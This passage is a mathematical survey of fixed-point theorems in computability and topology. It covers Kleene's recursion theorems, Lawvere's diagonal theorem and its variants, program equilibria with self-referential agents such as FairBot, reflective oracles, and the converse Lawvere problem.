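An extensional f also defines an operation on functions, F(φ_x) = φ_{f(x)}. F is well defined because all codes x for the same function give the same φ_{f(x)}. John Myhill and John Shepherdson proved in 1955 that every such F is continuous, meaning that each value of F(φ) depends on only finitely many values of φ.

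Kleene's first recursion theorem states that F has a least fixed point and that this function is computable. Let p_0 be a program that never halts, and let p_{n+1} = f(p_n). For the factorial, p_1 gives an answer only at 0, p_2 at 0 and 1, and so on. Each program agrees with the previous ones wherever they give answers. A program can therefore compute the least fixed point at x by running more and more of these programs on x in parallel and returning the first answer.

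The second theorem also gives a fixed point of F, but not always the least one. Rogers's counterexample is a transformation f that uses its own code to compute the program e that the second theorem produces for f. It maps e to a program t that always outputs 0, and leaves every other program unchanged. Since φ_e = φ_{f(e)} = φ_t, replacing e with t doesn't change the function computed. So f is extensional and F is the identity, whose least fixed point is the function that is undefined everywhere. The second theorem instead gives the constant function 0. Rogers also showed how to rewrite any extensional f, without changing F, so that the second theorem gives the least fixed point.

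### Is Kleene's theorem an instance of Lawvere's?

To derive Rogers's form from Lawvere's theorem, which concerns a map t: Y → Y, one must choose Y. If Y is the set of codes, t can be f itself, but the conclusion would be f(e) = e, which is false for f(x) = x + 1. If Y is the set of computable functions, the conclusion is Rogers's, but t must send φ_x to φ_{f(x)}. In the parity example, φ_{f(x)} depends on which code x one picks for the function, so t is not a map on Y.

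Yanofsky takes the second option. His two-way table has the entry φ_{φ_n(m)} in position (m, n), and for any computable h he defines t by t(φ_n) = φ_{h(n)}. This defines a map only when h is extensional. His calculation can nevertheless be carried out on codes alone. The s-m-n theorem gives a computable function s with φ_{s(m)} = φ_{h(φ_m(m))}. Let k be a code for s, and let e = φ_k(k) = s(k). Then

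φ_e = φ_{s(k)} = φ_{h(φ_k(k))} = φ_{h(e)}.

So the result holds for every h, although Yanofsky states the general theorem only for extensional h. He wrote in terms of sets and functions to reach more readers, but warned that without category theory we might "wave our hands at a potential error".

Bauer (2017) repairs the argument in *On fixed-point theorems in synthetic computability* by letting t have several values. A multi-valued map assigns one or more values to each element, and a fixed point is an element that is one of the values assigned to it. For Rogers's form, let t assign to each function g the values φ_{h(n)} for every code n of g. A fixed point is then a function g with some code n such that g = φ_{h(n)}. Since n is a code of g, φ_n = φ_{h(n)}.

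*Spreen spaces and the synthetic Kreisel-Lacombe-Shoenfield-Tseitin theorem* (2023) gives a short proof. Suppose an enumeration φ: ℕ → Y^ℕ includes every map from ℕ to Y, and let t assign one or more values in Y to each element of Y. For each n, choose g(n) from the values of t at φ(n)(n). Since g is a map from ℕ to Y, φ(k) = g for some k. Then φ(k)(k) = g(k), which is one of the values of t at φ(k)(k).

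The only new step is the choice of g. Bauer works in a constructive logic with the axiom of countable choice. One model of this logic is the effective topos, a mathematical universe in which every function from numbers to numbers is computable. In that model, each number n gives a particular code for φ(n)(n), and one can apply h to that code. Choosing for each element of Y could fail, because different codes for the same element could lead to different choices.

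Yury Ershov's generalisation of Kleene's theorem distinguishes codes from the objects they code. Barendregt and Terwijn (2018), in *Fixed point theorems for precomplete numberings*, consider a map γ from the natural numbers, which serve as codes, onto a set of objects. The map is *precomplete* if, for every partial computable function ψ, there is a computable function d, defined for every n, such that γ(d(n)) = γ(ψ(n)) whenever ψ(n) exists. Ershov proved that if γ is precomplete, then for every computable function f on codes there is an n such that n and f(n) code the same object, that is, γ(f(n)) = γ(n).

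The s-m-n theorem makes the numbering of computable functions precomplete. Lambda terms up to β-equality also have a precomplete numbering. Sentences of Peano arithmetic up to provable equivalence do not, because negation is computable on codes and no sentence is provably equivalent to its own negation.

Kavvos instead changes the fixed-point equation. His earlier paper *On the Semantics of Intensionality* (2016) compares Lawvere's argument with a diagonal proof that every extensional f gives an F with a fixed point, and finds them virtually identical. The key step of the diagonal proof also works when f is not extensional, but Lawvere's statement does not cover this case. The thesis therefore introduces *exposures*, which assign to each object an object of codes. Equal elements may have different codes, but equal codes must represent equal elements. An operation t goes from codes of Y to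 Y, and a fixed point is a y with y = t(⌜y⌝). Kavvos's intensional version of Lawvere's theorem gives conditions under which such fixed points exist.

*Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* (Ikeda, 2026) proves a fixed-point theorem of this kind from weaker assumptions: codes for objects and maps, an operation that substitutes one code into another, and an operation that quotes a code. The two operations correspond to app and gnum above. The theorem covers both the lambda-calculus version of Kleene's theorem and the diagonal lemma, which provides the self-referential sentences used to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

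It also implies Lawvere's theorem when the labelling map has a companion that assigns a label to every map, but Ikeda finds no immediate implication in general. The approach does not yet extend to typical programming languages because it requires that composing three programs give exactly the same text whichever two are composed first. This can fail when composition adds code to join the programs.

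Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different uses of "instance". Yanofsky calls a theorem an instance if its proof follows Lawvere's pattern, as the proof of Kleene's theorem does. Higuchi also counts Kleene's theorem as an application, and states which equality relation each application uses. Kavvos and Ikeda ask whether Lawvere's theorem itself gives the result, and it does not for operations that depend on a program's text. Bauer's theorem gives the full result, but it is a different theorem, about multi-valued maps.

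Sifnaios disagrees with Bauer on a point of mathematics. He counts the multi-valued version as part of Lawvere's scheme and accepts that it can handle programs that never halt, but he places programs that inspect text outside the scheme. Bauer's theorem covers these programs too, because a multi-valued map can include all the results that different texts for the same function produce.

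## Agents that can refer to their own and each other's programs

By Kleene's theorem, a program can obtain its own text. In some games, a program also receives its opponent's text. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, so players who choose independently both defect, although both would do better if both cooperated.

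In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which the players submit programs. Each program reads the other's text and outputs a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium because, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out, the players can submit programs that ignore their input and always defect. But this version also has a cooperative equilibrium.

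To build it, let f(c, x) be "cooperate" if x = c and "defect" otherwise. Kleene's theorem gives a program e that cooperates exactly when its opponent's text is e. If both players submit e, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else meets a defector and gets at most 1. Here is such a program in Python, which reads the opponent's text as a line of input:

```
s='s=%r;me=s%%s;print("C" if input()==me else "D")';me=s%s;print("C" if input()==me else "D")
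```

The variable `me` holds the whole line. This player's weakness is that it compares only texts. If someone adds a space to the end of one copy, the other copy defects against it, while the edited copy still cooperates because its `me` holds the original line. If two people had the same idea but wrote their programs separately, the programs would almost certainly defect against each other.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more tolerant player, which cooperates if the two programs are functionally equivalent. No program can decide functional equivalence in general, but a player can instead search for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The same paper uses language models as approximate interpreters of the opponent's code, which replaces an exact test with a prediction that may be wrong.

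A program that has both its own text and its opponent's may still not be able to work out what either player will do. For example, a program might simulate its opponent's play against it and copy the result. This works against a program that always cooperates, but against a copy of itself, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever moves. Because of the halting problem, no general test can determine in advance which simulations will end. The same obstacle applies to self-prediction, because a program can run any proposed predictor on its own text and then do the opposite of what was predicted.

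### A space of all agents

Agents can get around this by randomising their moves. Scott Garrabrant's *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2018, first posted in 2017) concerns agents that observe which agent they face and cooperate with some probability. If A is the space of agents, a policy is a function from A to [0, 1] that gives the probability of cooperating with each agent. Garrabrant considers only continuous policies, so a small change in the opponent changes that probability only slightly.

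Let φ: A → [0, 1]^A send each agent to its policy. The problem is whether any topological space A has a continuous surjective φ. Surjectivity means that every continuous policy towards agents belongs to some agent.

This is Lawvere's hypothesis with Y = [0, 1]. A diagonal argument can't rule it out, because that would require a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself without a fixed point, and no such map exists. If f is a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself, then f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so it equals 0 for some x in [0, 1]. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that every continuous map from a finite-dimensional closed ball to itself has a fixed point.

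For example, let q(a) = 1 − φ(a)(a), the policy of cooperating with agent a as often as a defects against itself. If p is an agent with this policy, then φ(p)(p) = 1 − φ(p)(p), so φ(p)(p) = 1/2. With only two truth values, no value of φ(p)(p) would satisfy this equation. The interval also can't be replaced by a circle. A quarter turn of the circle has no fixed point, so no space of agents could have every continuous policy with values on the circle. Any construction of a space of agents that would work equally well for the circle must therefore contain a mistake.

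The problem is called the converse Lawvere problem because one starts from a space with the fixed-point property and looks for the surjection. A solution that also covered balls of higher dimension would make Brouwer's theorem a corollary of Lawvere's.

A comment under Garrabrant's post shows that a reflexive object U would be enough if there were continuous maps [0, 1] → U → [0, 1] whose composite is the identity. Scott's models are reflexive objects, but no such maps exist for them. Each model has a least element, and the only open set containing it is the whole space, so every continuous map from the model to [0, 1] is constant.

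It is also too much to ask that φ be a homeomorphism, that is, have a continuous inverse. With a continuous inverse, the label of a policy would vary continuously with the policy. Lawvere's proof would then turn each continuous map t into a fixed point of t that varies continuously with t. Consider the maps

f_t(x) = max(0, min(1, x + t)),

which add t to x and cut the result off to [0, 1]. If t > 0, the only fixed point is 1. If t < 0, it is 0. At t = 0 every point is fixed, but no choice there can prevent the jump from 0 to 1. So even if every policy belongs to some agent, there can be no continuous method of finding an agent for a given policy.

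The commenters also ruled out a version for metric spaces, in which φ(a)(b) must be uniformly continuous in a and b together. The same bound then limits how much every agent's response can change over a given small distance. If there are agents arbitrarily close together, some uniformly continuous policy changes faster than this bound allows, so no agent has that policy. If all agents are at least some fixed distance apart, every function is uniformly continuous and Cantor's theorem applies.

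### FairBot and UnfairBot

Surjectivity implies that for each agent a, there is an agent that treats every opponent b the way b treats a. A fair agent treats every opponent the way that opponent treats it, which requires a stronger property than surjectivity.

Sam Eisenstat's *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) addresses this stronger question, which Garrabrant had also posed. The map φ is *ubiquitous* if for every continuous map ψ: A → [0, 1]^A there is an agent a with φ(a) = ψ(a). A ubiquitous map is surjective, since ψ can be any constant map. Kleene's theorem has the same form, with programs in place of agents and computable maps in place of continuous ones.

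To get FairBot, let ψ(a)(b) = φ(b)(a). Ubiquity gives an agent F with

φ(F)(b) = φ(b)(F) for every b,

so F cooperates with each opponent exactly as often as that opponent cooperates with F. Using 1 − φ(b)(a) instead gives UnfairBot, an agent G with φ(G)(b) = 1 − φ(b)(G).

Let F play G, and let p be the probability that F cooperates. Since F is fair, G also cooperates with probability p. But by definition, G cooperates with probability 1 − p. Hence p = 1 − p, so p = 1/2. If agents had to cooperate always or never, the two definitions would contradict each other.

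When FairBot plays a copy of itself, the condition reduces to p = p, which every probability satisfies, so fairness alone doesn't make the two cooperate. By contrast, the player that compares texts always cooperates with an exact copy.

### Reflective oracles

Eisenstat solved a version of both problems in which agents are programs and computability replaces continuity. A program may run forever on some inputs and so fail to specify a probability of cooperating. To deal with this, he used reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015).

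These oracles serve programs that can flip coins and query the oracle. A query names a program, an input and a rational number r, and asks roughly whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than r. The program in question may query the same oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) gives the definition in a convenient form. Each program and input must have a value q with

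P(output 1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(output 0).

The oracle answers 1 if r < q and 0 if r > q. If r = q, it may answer at random. If the program always outputs 0 or 1, then q is exactly its probability of outputting 1.

The oracle needs random answers to handle programs that contradict it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses Kleene's theorem to construct a program that queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability a, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a < 1/2, the correct answer is 1, so a would have to be 1. If a > 1/2, the correct answer is 0, so a would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so a must be 1/2.

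Finding consistent answers to all queries at once is a fixed-point problem, and the proof that a solution exists uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's to multi-valued maps. No reflective oracle is computable, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that one is limit computable, meaning that a program can make successive guesses that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities. The same paper shows that reflective oracles do not solve the halting problem. For a program that never halts, the definition allows any q from 0 to 1, so the oracle's answers need not show that the program runs forever.

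Eisenstat's main lemma uses q to complete such programs. A computable transformation τ turns any program i into a program τ(i) that outputs 0 or 1 with probability 1, and outputs each of them at least as often as i does. On a given input, τ(i) proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the interval [0, 1].
2. Query the oracle to find out whether q is above or below the midpoint.
3. Flip a fair coin. On heads, stop and output 1 for "above" or 0 for "below".
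4. On tails, keep the half that the oracle indicated and return to step 2.

For q = 0.7, the answers are that q is above 0.5, below 0.75, above 0.625, above 0.6875, and so on. The program outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.7, which is the binary expansion of 0.7. Each round ends the process with probability 1/2, so it stops with probability 1. If i already outputs 0 or 1 with probability 1, τ(i) has the same output probabilities, because neither can rise without the other falling.

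By this lemma, every policy has a name. Let φ(i)(n) be the probability that τ(i) outputs 1 on input n. If program i almost surely outputs 0 or 1 on every input, and g(n) is the probability that it outputs 1 on input n, then g = φ(i). Without the oracle this would be impossible, because no computable table F lists every computable function with values 0 and 1. The function 1 − F(n, n) is always missing. With the oracle, the function 1 − φ(n)(n) has a name i, so φ(i)(i) = 1 − φ(i)(i) = 1/2.

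By the recursion theorem, φ is ubiquitous among maps computable with the oracle. For any such map ψ, some computable function s takes each program i to a program s(i) that, on input n, outputs 1 with probability ψ(i)(n) and otherwise outputs 0. By Rogers's form of the theorem, some program i has the same output probabilities as s(i). Since this i almost surely stops, τ doesn't change these probabilities, so φ(i) = ψ(i).

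With access to the oracle, FairBot can now be written as a program. On input b, it runs τ(b) on FairBot's text and outputs the result. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, τ queries the oracle about FairBot instead of simulating it, which avoids the endless chain of simulations. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses a shared reflective oracle in the same way for players who reason about one another's reasoning.

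Eisenstat also used Lawvere's argument to derive Brouwer's theorem from the naming result. He noted that the derivation is circular, because the oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's theorem. His solution does not meet Garrabrant's requirement that similar agents behave similarly, because two programs whose texts differ by one character can have unrelated policies.

### Is there a topological solution?

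McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, gave a negative answer to the original question. His Theorem 3.1 says that no space A has a continuous surjection onto [0, 1]^A, provided this function space has the topology that makes it an exponential. The argument relies on Lawvere's proof being constructive, while Brouwer's theorem is not. McCallum considers only a collection of real numbers that contains everything computable from its members, and takes a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself that has no fixed point in the collection. If the surjection existed, Lawvere's proof would provide such a fixed point.

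This proof has a gap as written, because it needs a map that does not exist in one dimension. Let f be a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself that is computable from members of the collection. If f fixes a rational number, the collection contains that number. Otherwise, f(m) differs from m at every rational m, so a computation can determine which is larger, and repeatedly halving the interval leads to a fixed point in the collection. Brouwer's theorem is non-constructive in this sense only starting in two dimensions, where some computable maps of the square have no computable fixed point.

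McCallum also proposed a positive result that uses two topologies on the same set of agents. The agents are strings of 0s and 1s whose length is the first uncountable ordinal. The topology is finer when the agents choose policies than when other agents observe them. He argued that, with these topologies, there is a continuous surjection from the agents onto the policies, with an additional property that makes Lawvere's proof work.

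He stated this for a class of spaces that includes all closed balls. Among other conditions, he required the space to be contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself, but he added that the proof makes no essential use of this. The circle meets his other conditions, so the same proof would show that a quarter turn of the circle has a fixed point, when in fact it moves every point. Some step must fail for the circle, but it is not clear from the proof which one.

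Higuchi's October 2026 survey records both results without reproducing their proofs. Given these gaps, the topological question is best regarded as open. The gaps do not affect the arguments against a homeomorphism and against the uniformly continuous version.

### A universe with countably many real numbers

Eisenstat expected that one could recast his result in a cartesian closed category resembling the effective topos. A topos is a cartesian closed category that can serve as a universe of sets with its own logic. In *The Countable Reals*, Bauer and Hanson (2026) constructed a topos with the kind of surjection Eisenstat wanted, though for a different purpose and without reflective oracles. In their topos, the natural numbers map onto the real numbers.

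The construction starts from a sequence μ of numbers in [0, 1] that Joseph Miller discovered. Programs can read the binary digits of μ's entries and compute a real number from them. The same sequence can have several descriptions, because 0.1000… and 0.0111… both represent 1/2, and a program's result may depend on which description it reads. If program n computes the same number in [0, 1] from every description of μ, that number is μ(n), so μ contains the results of programs that read μ itself. Miller's proof that such a sequence exists uses a generalisation of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

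Cantor's diagonal method can still compute a number that differs from every μ(n), but the number depends on how the entries are described. To avoid an entry x, the method must first establish that x > 2/5 or that x < 3/5. When both are true, different descriptions of x can lead to different choices. In Bauer and Hanson's topos, a real number must come from a program that gives the same number for every description, so Cantor's method does not produce a new real number.

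They prove that the natural numbers also map onto [0, 1]^ℕ, the set of infinite sequences in [0, 1]. This is Lawvere's hypothesis with A = ℕ and Y = [0, 1], so every map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. Splitting a sequence in [0, 1] into n sequences gives a sequence of points in the n-dimensional cube. The natural numbers therefore also map onto the set of sequences in the cube, and Lawvere's theorem gives Brouwer's theorem in the topos. Like Eisenstat's derivation, the construction already relies on a theorem like Brouwer's outside the topos.

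In exchange, the topos has a weaker logic. Countable choice, the principle that allows infinitely many choices in sequence, fails in it, and so does the law of excluded middle. For example, one cannot always decide whether two real numbers are equal. But Bauer and Hanson use the cut-off map from the homeomorphism argument to prove that every real number t is at least 0 or at most 0, which constructive logic alone doesn't prove. The map f_t has some fixed point y, and either y > 1/3 or y < 2/3. In the first case t cannot be negative, since the only fixed point would then be 0. In the second case t cannot be positive.

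A function that chose such a y for each t would jump at t = 0, and Bauer and Hanson prove that no function on the real numbers in their topos has a jump. So no function in the topos selects a fixed point of f_t for every t, even though each f_t has one there.
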